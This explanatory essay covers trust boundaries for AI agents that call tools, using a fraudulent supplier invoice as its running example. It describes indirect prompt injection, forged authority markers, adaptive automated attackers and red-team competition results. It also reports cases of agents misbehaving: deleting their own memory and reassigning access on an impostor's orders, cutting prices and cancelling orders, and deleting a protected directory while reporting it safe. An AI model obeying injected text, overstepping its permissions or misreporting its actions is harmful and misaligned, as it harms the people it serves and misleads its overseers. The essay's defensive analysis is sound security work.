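# Trust boundaries for AI agents that call outside tools and services

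## What a trust boundary is and where an agent crosses one

An AI agent is a language model joined to a program that lets it call tools repeatedly to carry out a user's task. The tools are ordinary software, such as a mailbox, a web browser, a database search or a payment service. Much of what the agent reads through them comes from people other than its user, and much of what it does happens on computers that other people run. A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parties or components trusted to different degrees. An agent crosses these boundaries many times in a single task, usually with no visible sign.

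For example, a finance manager at a small firm uses a bookkeeping agent and has told it to pay the invoices that came in this week. One email, from a sender using the name of a supplier, Northfield Supplies, requests payment of an invoice to a new bank account. The request may be genuine, since companies do change banks, or it may be fraud. Everything the agent can find out about it will reach the model as text that somebody wrote.

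### Terms from ordinary computer security

Computer security had terms for this kind of problem long before language models. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and therefore as the unit of accountability. Ross Anderson's *What Is Security Engineering?* uses the term more broadly to include a person, a role, a laptop, a communications channel, or a compound such as Bob acting for Alice in her absence, which is close to an agent's situation. For agents, the useful definition is a person, organisation or program on whose behalf someone or something can act. When the bookkeeping agent pays an invoice, it acts for the firm. Northfield is also a principal, with authority over its own goods and prices but not over the firm's money.

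A security policy is a short statement of what a system has to protect and how. Anderson gives the example of a rule that two managers must authorize every transaction over $1,000,000. The bookkeeping firm's policy might be that money goes only to accounts a member of staff has confirmed. A trusted component is one whose failure can break the policy, while a trustworthy component is one that will not fail. Anderson takes this definition from the US National Security Agency and imagines one of its employees selling key material to a foreign diplomat. The employee is trusted, because his actions can break the agency's policy, but he is not trustworthy.

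The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software in which a fault could break a system's security policy. Components outside it can misbehave without endangering security. Designers try to keep the base small because someone has to review it. Researchers have proved that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, is correct against its specification, but nobody has done anything comparable for a large language model.

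Whether the model belongs to the trusted computing base depends on how the firm built its agent. If only the model's judgement prevents a fraudulent email from causing a bank transfer, the model is in the base, however reliable it is. If a separate program refuses every transfer to an unconfirmed account, the policy holds even when the model is wrong about the email.

That separate program is a simple reference monitor, a component outside the model that checks every action against a policy. It must resist tampering, be impossible to bypass, and be small enough for people to analyse in full. A second language model reviewing payments would be too large to analyse in full, and it would probably fail to resist tampering too, because the text it reviews could sway its decision.

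Trust boundaries can concern data or power. Data crosses one when text enters a program from an untrusted source, such as a web form or a network connection. An application crosses one when it gains administrator rights, which let its commands do more. An agent crosses a data boundary when it reads the Northfield email and a power boundary when it makes a payment with the firm's credentials. The standard mistake is to let data in unchecked and then treat it as if it had come from inside the boundary.

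### One cycle of the agent

The host is the ordinary program around the model. It assembles the model's input and carries out the tool calls the model proposes. The model only reads and writes text, so it can affect the world only through the host. This happens in a loop of four steps.

The host first builds the context, which is all the text the model receives at one step. For the bookkeeping agent, that text has several authors.

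| Text in the context | Who wrote it | Who else could have altered it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (the agent's standing instructions) | The agent's developer or the firm | Nobody outside, under the attacker model below |
| User's request | The finance manager | Nobody outside, unless the manager pasted in someone else's words |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever runs each tool | The same operator, at a later date |
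| Memory from earlier tasks | The model or the host | Anyone whose text the agent was reading at the time |
| Tool results | The tool's operator, often passing on other people's text | Anyone who can write to the source, such as the sender of an email or the owner of a web page |

Only the top two rows come from people the firm has chosen to obey, and in a long task those rows may make up a small fraction of the total.

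The model then proposes a tool call, a structured request with a tool name and arguments. Many agents format these calls using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for discovering and calling tools that servers offer. An example in the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement has the tool name "search" and one argument, the query "otters". A payment call would name the payment tool and give an amount, a payee and an account number. The model writes the call, and an outsider cannot edit it directly, but anyone whose words are in the context may have influenced it. If the model copied the account number from the email, the email's sender chose the most important argument. Prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, can also determine which tool the model calls.

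At the third step the host executes the call, turning text into an action. The host is the last component the firm controls before the request leaves. It also attaches the firm's credentials, which are signatures, tokens or other evidence that the receiving side can check and that others cannot easily produce. This makes the host the natural place for a check. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing security policies and user consent. A draft page on tools from the same project adds that there "SHOULD" always be a human able to deny a tool call. In technical standards "SHOULD" marks a recommendation, so a host that makes a payment without asking anyone can still conform. Once the request has left, whoever runs the receiving service sees the arguments and decides what to do with them.

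Finally, the service returns a result and the host adds it to the context. The service's operator sends the result, but someone else may have written the content. A trustworthy mail provider, for example, still delivers deceptive emails as written. An MCP server can also respond to a call by requesting more input instead of returning a result. It might request a confirmation from the user, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached. Either way, the loop starts again with a longer context. Anything that came in with the result can influence every later step until the host removes it, so a sentence in an email opened at the start of a task can affect a payment twenty calls later.

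### MCP and A2A

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026, *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*). An MCP server offers tools, data and prompt templates, and it can run on the user's own machine or on the internet. The host creates a separate client for each server, and each client connects only to that server. Under MCP's design principles, a server receives only the information it needs and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This isolation applies to the connections but not to the model's context, where output from all the servers appears together and the model routinely carries data from one tool to the next. The MCP announcement recommends this for keeping track of state: a tool returns an identifier, and the model passes it back as an argument in later calls. MCP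 does not cover how an application manages its context, so the host's developer has to decide whether to record which words came from which server.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a standard that lets one agent find another and delegate a task to it. Google launched it in April 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). An A2A agent publishes an agent card, a file with its name, skills, endpoint and authentication requirements, usually at a fixed path on its website. Another agent reads the card, sends a task and follows its progress until it gets the result. Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, describe a restaurant manager's agent that uses MCP to read the restaurant's inventory and A2A to order ingredients from suppliers' agents. With an MCP tool,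 the host controls the connection and the security boundary around it, but with A2A the remote agent decides how to do the work. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, calls the remote agent opaque because the client never sees its tools, memory, model or plan. The restaurant's agent can check what the supplier's agent returns, but it can't see how that agent produced it or whose text that agent read along the way.

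### The Northfield invoice

The bookkeeping agent can read the firm's mailbox, search its supplier records, open web pages and make payments from its bank account. The email from "Northfield Supplies" has an invoice attached. The sender writes that Northfield has changed banks, gives the new account number and links to a page with the details. Northfield also offers its customers a payment tool, an MCP server for paying invoices.

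On the finance manager's screen this would look like one decision, to pay or not to pay. For the agent it breaks up into separate questions:

- Does the email contain instructions? Part of the text may be there for the model to obey, with no purpose for a human bookkeeper.
- Who sent it? The supplier's name in the message is an identity claim, a statement of who someone is, and it proves nothing until somebody checks it against a credential.
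- Where do the link and the account number lead? Both are addresses, identifiers that determine where a request or a payment goes, whatever name appears next to them.
- Which supplier record did the search return? The record may be out of date, or it may belong to another company with a similar name.
- What does the supplier's payment tool say about itself? Its operator wrote the description, and the code behind it may do something else.
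- Whose authority pays? The request came from outside, while the power to move the money belongs to the firm. A program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks that authority is a confused deputy.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Suppose the firm establishes that the email came from Northfield's mail system. The account number could still be wrong, because a thief may have taken over a clerk's mailbox there. Even if the account is Northfield's, the firm still does not know whether it owes this sum or whether anyone with the power to approve the payment has done so.

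Experiments with groups of cooperating agents give some support for treating the questions separately. In *Agent-Canary-Mas*, Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026) built 975 pairs of tasks across five business domains. The tasks in each pair had the same goal, roles and tools, but differed in one property under a participant's control, which was harmless in one version and malicious in the other. They measured whether the deception worked at the point where it entered and, separately, whether it changed the outcome of the task. The success rate at the point of entry was often 90 per cent or more, while the share of those successes that led to real consequences ranged from 7.1 to 100 per cent.

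One of their illustrations resembles the Northfield case. A coordinating agent picks the wrong payment service because of misleading information in a directory, then passes that service's reply to the agent that handles payments. The payment agent may accept the reply and mark the batch as ready, or it may look for evidence of approval and put the batch on hold. The range of 7 to 100 per cent is too wide to predict how a particular bookkeeping agent would fare, but it does show that an agent can get one question wrong and still lose nothing, provided a later step checks a different question and gets it right.

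### The attacker

The attacker here is someone who can write content that the agent reads, or run a service that it calls, but who cannot alter the host or the system prompt. Writing content is easy, since anyone with the firm's address can email it and anyone can publish a web page that a search might find. Running a service takes somewhat more work, because the attacker has to set up a server and get the agent to connect to it. The attacker then writes the tool's description, sees every argument the agent sends and can return any result. The host holds the firm's credentials, so the attacker can exploit them only by getting the agent to use or reveal them.

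Liu and colleagues assume a narrower adversary, a legitimate participant with one valid account who publishes and returns only what that role permits. They exclude stolen credentials, collusion, supply-chain attacks and compromised hosts. The impostor in the Northfield case needs no account with the firm and may be writing from a mailbox stolen from the real supplier.

Their model also explains how an attacker can do harm without breaking into anything. For an object *x*, such as a message or a result, and an action *a* that somebody wants to base on it, they require two conditions to hold together:

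Auth(*x*, *a*) = Valid(*x*) ∧ Allowed(*x*, *a*)

Valid means that *x* meets the protocol's requirements for identity, format and interaction. Allowed means that the roles and the task give *x* authority over *a*. Signatures and credentials are evidence only of validity. If the real Northfield sends a correctly signed message saying that the payment has been approved, the message is valid, but it does not authorize the payment, because a supplier cannot approve its customer's spending.

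An ordinary break-in on the firm's computers would defeat the assumption that an attacker cannot reach the host. The attacker could then use the payment credentials on the host to make the transfer without having to deceive the model.

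## Instructions and data in the same input

The bookkeeping agent has to open the invoice attached to the Northfield email to find the amount. Suppose the file also contains an instruction, in white text on a white page, for any software that reads it to save the new account number as the supplier's confirmed account before paying. The finance manager would not see the instruction, but the model receives it along with the amount and the due date, and may follow it.

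Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The attacker leaves text where an agent working for somebody else will read it, whereas in a direct injection the attacker types to the model. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) trace the distinction to Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and to Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), whose *Not what you've signed up for* dealt with attacks on real applications. The attack can work even when the mail server, the file reader and the host all work correctly, because the failure happens when the model chooses its next tool call.

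Many researchers conclude that a program outside the model must enforce the boundary between the firm's instructions and other people's text. The argument has four premises:

1. All the text a model receives arrives as one sequence of tokens, with no separate channel for instructions.
2. Anyone who can write content can imitate marks of authority in it.
3. Training makes a model less likely to follow injected instructions, but it guarantees nothing against attackers who adapt.
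4. For some actions, a single success is very costly.

If all four hold, the model's judgement should not be the only obstacle to those actions.

### One sequence of tokens

Before the model runs, software converts the context into tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. The host adds role markers, special tokens that show where the system prompt, the user's request or a tool result begins. Developers often add their own delimiters, such as tags around the text of an email. The model uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, and the process repeats until the answer or tool call is complete.

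Markers affect the model's behavior because its training conversations contained them. A model that has seen many examples in which the system prompt took precedence will tend to give it precedence. But a marker is only another token, and no step in the computation stops words in a tool result from affecting the next tool call. Developers cannot simply block that influence, because the agent needs it to do useful work, such as paying the amount listed on an invoice.

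Databases once had a problem that looks similar. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and a careless program builds a query by pasting a supplier's name into the middle of a command. This allows SQL injection, in which someone enters a "name" containing SQL punctuation to end the command early and add another. The remedy is a parameterised query. The program first sends a command with a blank for the name, and the database works out the command's structure. The program sends the name separately to fill the blank, and the database only compares it with other names, whatever characters it contains.

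In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent of the remedy for SQL injection. He was writing for security professionals who assumed that the two problems were alike. A database handles commands and data differently, so engineers can enforce the difference, but a model only predicts the next token. Detecting attacks, marking data and training models to prefer real instructions all try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He thinks it very possible that engineers will never be able to fully mitigate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. As a warning, he notes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when SQL was already a core part of many websites, and that it took a decade of breaches to bring in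 better defaults.

Ordinary computers also keep programs and data in the same memory, and engineers found ways to separate them. David C himself mentions a feature of ARM processors that tags memory by purpose and enforces the tags. So a single sequence does not prove that separation is impossible, and somebody may yet build a model whose architecture treats tokens from different sources differently. For models in use today, the comparison still supports David C's argument, because a processor enforces the separation in hardware, whereas a model that has learned to respect a marker is only less likely to act on the text it encloses.

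That learned tendency can still be strong. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, compares eleven models on two sets of simulated tasks. The testers planted one fixed message in a tool result, written as if it came from the user. They then added a short policy to the developer's prompt: tool outputs are data, and only the user's request expresses what the user wants. On the first set of tasks, the attack success rate fell from 43.4 to 1.1 per cent against Inkling 1T and from 32.5 to 5.2 per cent against GPT-OSS-120B. Neither model became much worse at ordinary tasks. But the policy is only more text in the context, and on the second set of tasks GPT-OSS-120B still carried out 11.6 per cent of the injected instructions with the policy in place.

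### Imitating marks of authority

An attacker who writes an email can put anything official-looking in it, such as a system notice, an extra conversation turn in which the user seems to give permission, or a passage that resembles the model's own reasoning. Attackers can also plant text that falsely claims authority in an agent's memory or a tool's description. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attacks in a public competition into 27 strategies, and imitating the model's reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3 per cent. The most widely effective template presented the conversation as a simulation and included a fake control panel for it. With small changes of wording, it worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and against nine models.

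To prevent exact forgery, the software that turns text into tokens can reserve the role markers for the host, so that the same characters in an email are treated as ordinary text. The host can also remove anything that matches its own delimiters. These measures take little effort and stop attacks that need a perfect copy. They do much less against loose imitations, because the model also responds to text that only resembles the host's. For example, a control panel for an imaginary simulation matches nothing the host could search for.

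Any single trick may not stay effective for long. About 3.2 per cent of attempts succeeded across the whole competition, so imitation reasoning was only somewhat better than average. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a class of direct injections that also rely on imitation reasoning, which succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10 per cent of the time against the newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

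Attackers can also do without marks of authority. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which a fraudster gives a person a plausible reason to do something. Honest suppliers write "please update our details before you pay" every day, so an agent can't tell from the wording alone whether to act on the request. That depends on who sent it and what the sender is entitled to decide. David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases because an attacker can keep rewording the same request.

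### Training models to rank their instructions

The best argument for relying on the model to enforce the boundary is that developers now train it to do so. In instruction-priority training, they give the model conversations in which instructions of different rank conflict and reward it for following the higher-ranked one. The system prompt outranks the user, and both outrank anything in a tool result. OpenAI reported that this kind of training raised GPT-5 Mini's score on conflicts between developer and user from 0.83 to 0.95. Its score on a test of difficult science questions did not change, but a measure of how well its answers compared with others fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

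OpenAI has since built a model, GPT-Red, to attack its other models. The company trained it by self-play, rewarding GPT-Red when it caused a failure and the defending models when they resisted and finished the user's task. As each side improved, the other's task became harder. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections and scores above 97 per cent on several benchmarks of indirect injection in browsing and developer tools. The company found no loss of ordinary ability. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company also uses automated attackers to find weaknesses in its browser agent.

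These are the developer's own figures, and the 0.05 per cent rate measures resistance to the same attacker that supplied the training examples. If every attacker faced that rate, many firms could stop worrying about low-value tasks. The rate covers direct injections, whereas the line hidden in the Northfield invoice is an indirect one. OpenAI elsewhere calls robustness to such attacks a "hard, open problem".

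### The public competition

The security company Gray Swan ran a competition with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

In each scenario, an agent was partway through a task, and the participant wrote part of an email, file or web page that the agent was about to read. In one scenario, the user had asked about urgent emails, and the participant tried to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if a program verified that the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model judged that the agent's final reply hid this from the user.

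Attack success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 17-fold difference. Participants succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and against Opus 4.5 in 13. General ability predicted resistance poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues attributed most of the variation to model family and training, which supports the view that training improves resistance.

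The rules favoured the attackers. They could see the whole conversation and knew which tool call they had to trigger, whereas a fraudster writing to the bookkeeping firm would have to guess both. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off their filters, and most models ran without extended reasoning. For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues describe their figures as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn.

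OpenAI's later work casts doubt on that description. OpenAI found that human attackers had broken GPT-5.1 in 13 per cent of the scenarios in its own copy of the competition, while GPT-Red broke it in 84 per cent. The competition's rates therefore measure what those participants achieved in the time they had, and a stronger attacker can do much better under similar rules.

Developers have since replaced many of the models in the competition. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Gray Swan held further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It has also organised a three-week public bug bounty, in which participants attack production agent software. The bounty should better show how agents perform with their normal protections switched on.

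### Attackers who adapt

A test with a fixed message measures resistance only to that message, but a real attacker who fails can change the text and try again. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used such adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Dziemian and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that these attacks easily bypass defences with reported attack success rates of 0 per cent.

Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, automated the process. They took a small open model and trained it to write injections. For each task the attacking model wrote a group of *K* injections, received a reward for every one that worked, and learned by comparing the successes with the failures. If each injection has a chance *s* of working, the chance that a group contains at least one success and at least one failure is

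1 − (1 − *s*)^*K* − *s*^*K*

Against a well-defended model, *s* is almost zero, so this chance is too, and the attacker learns nothing. Two earlier training methods scored 0 per cent against GPT-5.6-Terra in the same tests.

Yin and colleagues got round the difficulty by training the attacker on easier targets first. After training against GPT-5-nano alone, it failed in all 1,800 attempts on Terra, a result that might well have led a developer to call Terra secure. They then trained it against GPT-5.6-Luna, a model of intermediate resistance, which raised its success rate on Terra to 1.9 per cent and gave it enough successes to learn from. After a final round of training against Terra itself, the attacker succeeded on 18.3 per cent of single tries across the full benchmark and broke 45.0 per cent of the test cases within ten tries.

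The trained attacker also worked against models it had not been trained against. A standard fixed attack had a 0 per cent success rate against GPT-6-Luna, but the trained attacker succeeded in 47.3 per cent of cases within ten tries. It succeeded in 87.1 per cent of cases against a model that other researchers had trained to resist adaptive attacks. As its targets became more resistant, its method changed. Early injections told the model to abandon the user's task, which is the sort of open conflict that instruction-priority training teaches a model to notice. Later ones left the user's task in place and presented the attacker's request as part of it.

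GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks far better. The attacker succeeded on 2.9 per cent of single tries and in 7.3 per cent of cases within ten tries, which is the best independent evidence that training can make successful indirect attacks rare. But Yin and colleagues could not afford to train their attacker against Sol. On the subset of tasks they used for training, it already succeeded against Sol on 7.9 per cent of tries. Training against Terra raised the attacker's success rate on the same subset from 1.9 to 29.2 per cent, so Sol's low rate might not last if the attacker were trained against it too. In these simulations, the attacker knew the user's task and could query its target many times, and a criminal would need some substitute for both.

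### What repetition does to a low rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At the competition's lowest success rate, 0.5 per cent, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63 per cent, chance of succeeding at least once. Reaching roughly the same chance takes 11 attempts at a rate of 8.5 per cent and about 2,000 at 0.05 per cent. By lowering the success rate, better training proportionally increases the number of attempts an attacker needs, which is valuable when attempts are expensive or easy to notice. Emails are cheap to send, and failed attempts are easy to notice only if somebody is looking for them.

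The formula can overstate the risk, because attempts on the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose half of all tasks are immune and each attempt on the others has a 1 per cent chance of success. The average rate is still 0.5 per cent, but 200 attempts on a randomly chosen task have about a 43 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The results of Yin and colleagues show this pattern. The third column of the table gives the formula's results for their single-try rates.

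| Target model | One try | Ten tries, if independent | Ten tries, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 18.3% | 87% | 45.0% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 91% | 47.3% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 6.6% | 49% | 21.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2.9% | 25% | 7.3% |

The competition's results were similar. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, or about 320 for each of the 37 scenarios. If the attempts had been independent and spread evenly, participants should have broken about 80 per cent of the scenarios, but they broke 35 per cent. Part of the gap may be because participants concentrated on the scenarios they liked.

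Attack attempts are also not always independent, which can help the attacker. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already succeeded, at least half worked again on the same Claude or GPT model. An attacker who has found a working text therefore has a much better chance than 0.5 per cent when reusing it. The text may also work on other models. The 44 attacks in their sample that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time against the other models. Firms that use the same model share its weaknesses, so an attacker could use one working text against many of them in the same week.

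Automated attackers can easily make hundreds of attempts. Gray Swan's attacking program, Shade, made up to 200 attempts in each scenario against Reflection's Beam model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* records that, in the group of tests that included indirect injection, individual attempts rarely worked, but persistent search could still find a working attack in most scenarios.

David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works, and the failures may reveal it. Logging them helps only if the attacker practises on the live system. OpenAI tested GPT-Red on an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red refined its attack on a simulated copy, then used it on the real agent. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancelled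 another customer's order.

### Where a check outside the model helps

The harm from a successful injection depends on the task. An injection into an agent that summarises newsletters may spoil a summary. Banks can sometimes recall a fraudulent payment, and firms still employ people even though people also fall for false invoices. An attack that deceives one agent may still fail if later steps catch the error, as Liu and colleagues found. A firm could therefore treat prompt injection as an ordinary business risk, multiply the probability of a loss by its size, and compare the result with the wages saved.

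The probability is the weak point in that calculation because it rises with the attacker's effort, and attackers try harder when there is more money to gain. The competition offered $40,000 in prizes across all its participants, while a single thief could gain more than that by diverting one supplier payment. A rate measured on low-value tasks is therefore a poor guide to what will happen to an agent with access to a company's bank account.

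David C advises developers to assume that an attacker can do whatever the agent's tools allow, and to limit the damage with safeguards that contain no language model. He suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. The bookkeeping firm's rule against transfers to unconfirmed accounts is one such safeguard, provided that the model cannot mark an account as confirmed. The line hidden in the invoice targeted the record of which accounts are confirmed.

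Such a rule protects only against harm that someone could describe in advance. Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions that resembled the agent's ordinary work. An email assistant must be able to mark messages as read, and a simple rule cannot tell an email about a contract deadline from the newsletters around it. The model's own resistance remains the main protection against errors of this kind, so training still matters even where outside checks exist.

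A stricter principle, which David C takes from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, would cover more cases. When a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. After opening the Northfield email, the agent could do only what Northfield is allowed to do, which does not include spending the firm's money. Applied literally, the principle would stop the fraud, but it would also stop the agent from paying any genuine invoice. Workable designs therefore separate the part of the system that plans the payment from the part that reads the supplier's text, or have the agent prepare a payment for someone else to approve.

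## Identity claims and how to verify them

An agent can limit its actions to those a message's author is entitled to take only if its host knows who the author is. The Northfield email has a supplier's name on it, and there are five things between that name and a payment.

A display name is the label people see, and the sender usually chooses it. A stable identifier is a value that stays the same when the name changes, such as the supplier number in the firm's accounts. A credential, such as a signature or token, is evidence for an identity claim. Authentication is the check that links a credential to an identifier, and authorization is the decision about what the holder of that identifier may do. Agents often authorize a request based on the display name, without authenticating the sender.

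*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a collection of case studies in which researchers attacked working agents, describes an impersonation on the chat service Discord. Someone changed their display name to "Chris", the name of the agent's owner, and asked for privileged actions. In a channel with an existing conversation history, the agent noticed that the sender's Discord user ID, which does not change with the display name, was not the owner's, and it refused. The impostor then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no history to go on, and it accepted the name. It followed the impostor's instructions to delete the files holding its memory and tool settings and to reassign administrative access. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one found this route, so the case shows that the failure is possible but not how common it is. *Agents of Chaos* proposes writing the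 owner's user ID into the agent's instructions, but the host could compare the two IDs more reliably without a language model.

People also try to prove who they are by what they know. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) posed as a developer of each of five models, and all five said they could not verify the claim. The researchers then asked for a test that would tell a developer from an ordinary user. Claude declined because it had no way to check the answers. ChatGPT wrote questions but maintained that good answers would show knowledge, not identity. Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2 wrote the questions, marked the answers and accepted the claim, although the answers drew only on public documentation and general engineering knowledge. When asked, Qwen and Mistral said the user's new status brought no extra access, but this is only the models' own account,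 since Abbas and Xu did not observe them using any tools. A fraudster who quotes last month's invoice number to the bookkeeping firm offers the same kind of proof, as could anyone who has read a Northfield clerk's mailbox.

Even a proper credential leaves room for impersonation. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) defines it, in slightly simplified notation, as

Impersonates(*X*, *v*, *σ*) = CheckProof(*v*, *σ*) ∧ Owner(*v*) ≠ *X*

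A party *X* presents an identifier *v* with a proof *σ*. *X* is an impersonator if *σ* passes the identity check but *v* belongs to someone else. Authorization requires that the user owns the agent and has delegated the permission to it, and that the delegation has not expired or been revoked. Passing the identity check does not establish any of these conditions.

### What the Northfield email establishes

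A sender can put any address in an email's "From" line, so the address is no better proof of identity than the name beside it.

A domain signature is evidence of which domain an email came from. Under the DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) standard, Northfield's mail server signs the body and some of the headers with a private key. The firm's server fetches the matching public key from the signing domain's DNS records, which only the domain's operator should be able to change. DKIM does not require the signing domain to match the "From" address, so a fraudster could show Northfield's address and sign with their own domain. Another standard, DMARC, checks that the two match. The firm still has to compare the domain with the one it recorded for Northfield, since a lookalike domain can have a valid signature.

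| What the firm has | What it establishes | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The sender's name | Nothing about who sent the email | Anyone could have typed it |
| An unchecked address at Northfield's domain | Nothing about who sent the email | Anyone could have typed that too |
| A valid signature from the domain on file, matching the address | Northfield's mail system signed the message, and nobody has changed the signed parts | The clerk who wrote it may have no authority to change bank details |
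| The same signature on a message from a stolen mailbox | Exactly the same | A thief wrote the message |

The firm cannot tell from the signature whether the clerk or the thief sent a message, because Northfield's server signs for both. The firm needs evidence that does not pass through the mailbox, such as a call to a phone number already in its records.

The result of the check also has to reach the agent by a route the sender cannot imitate. A sender can write in an email that its signature is valid, so the host should take the result from the firm's own mail server and act on it in code.

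### Forged notices in an agent's memory

Memory poses a similar problem, because a record the agent saved earlier may contain text that someone else wrote. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested how models respond when such a record is falsely presented as authoritative. The agent managed files and had a tool for deleting them. Its memory held one record with an instruction to preserve a project directory and another, forged to look like an official notice, with an order to carry out a clean-up. The system prompt told the agent to consult its memory and did not prohibit deletion. The deletions were simulated, so the experiment measured what the models tried to do.

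In the broadest test, Leong used 50 wordings of the forged notice, ten times each, on 29 models. After failed calls, 14,294 trials remained.

| What the model did | Trials |
|---|---|
| Tried to delete the protected directory by name | 164 |
| Tried to delete a directory containing it, or left the directory blank | 1,659 |
| Tried to delete something else | 1,028 |
| Made no deletion call | 11,443 |

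Before collecting the data, Leong decided to count only calls that named the protected directory. There were 164 of these, which gives an attack success rate of 1.21 per cent when each model has equal weight. Adding the 1,659 calls on a directory containing it raises the rate to 12.9 per cent, and counting every deletion call raises it to 20.2 per cent. The rates differ so much because none of the 50 wordings named a directory, so the model had to choose one. It usually chose the parent, "/workspace", instead of "/workspace/project" inside it.

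For someone who wants to keep the project, 12.9 per cent is the most informative figure, since deleting a folder normally deletes its contents. Leong chose this way of counting after seeing the data, which is a reason for caution, but the argument for it does not depend on the data. Rates varied widely between models. Eight of the 29 never made such a call, while 13 did so in more than 5 per cent of trials. Two other models judged what the agents wrote after trying to delete the parent directory. In 62 per cent of these cases, the agent reported a deletion and also stated or implied that the protected directory was safe.

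Without the forged record, the pooled rate under the 12.9 per cent rule was 0.08 per cent, so the record made a difference. But its claim of authority may not have been the reason. Leong gave ten models a casual request from a colleague, with no rank or priority attached, explaining that the directory held old scratch files. All ten carried it out, each in 71 to 150 of 150 trials, and six obeyed it more often than the forged notice. The agent had no instruction to keep the files in this test, so obeying broke no rule, but the results show how readily the models acted on a note whose author nobody had verified.

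Claims of authority mattered more when the requested action was prohibited. In another test, the system prompt allowed only reading, and the user asked for a deletion. A record stating that permissions were temporarily elevated led to a deletion call in 53 of 150 trials, and GPT-4.1-mini made 50 of those calls. A record of equal length that gave only a practical reason led to none. Teaching a model to be suspicious of official-sounding language would therefore stop some attacks and miss others. GPT-5.5 refused every notice full of words such as "override", but carried out 84 per cent of calmly worded requests that claimed no authority.

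These results come from the second version of the study, dated 20 October 2026, which corrects the first. The first version reported that GPT-4.1-mini had detected the forgery in 98.7 per cent of trials and deleted the files in 99.3 per cent, suggesting that the model recognised the forgery and deleted the files anyway. The detection score came from a keyword search, and the keywords mostly appeared in sentences denying that anything was forged. When Leong repeated the test with two judge models, they never agreed that a response had called the notice fabricated, and one judge found only a single such response out of 150. In a larger re-run that asked models to examine the notice first, only 25 of 509 responses with a deletion call also expressed doubt about the notice. Leong has not released the data, and no one else has replicated the work, so the exact rates deserve less confidence than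 the general pattern.

### How a host checks a signature

Leong also built a reference monitor that checks each memory record before the model sees it. Whether the item is a memory record, an email or an agent card, a sound check goes through roughly the same steps:

1. The host decides whose signature it expects, using its own records and not the name in the message.
2. It obtains that party's key from a source the sender does not control.
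3. It puts the signed content into a standard form, because the same data can have different spacing or a different order of fields. The signature itself stays out of the signed content.
4. It runs the verification algorithm. Changing even one character of the content makes the check fail.
5. It compares the signed time with its own clock and rejects anything too old.
6. It looks up the nonce, a value that the signer uses only once, and rejects the message if it has seen that nonce before.

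How much the check proves depends on where the host got the key. If the host took both the name and the key from the same email, a forger could supply a matching pair and pass every time. *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, offers two ways to obtain a key. An organisation can publish one at a fixed location on its website, but then the proof is only as good as the organisation's control of its domain. For short-lived agents, the identifier can be the public key itself. The host then needs no lookup, but it learns only that the sender holds the matching private key, so someone must still establish that the key belongs to Northfield.

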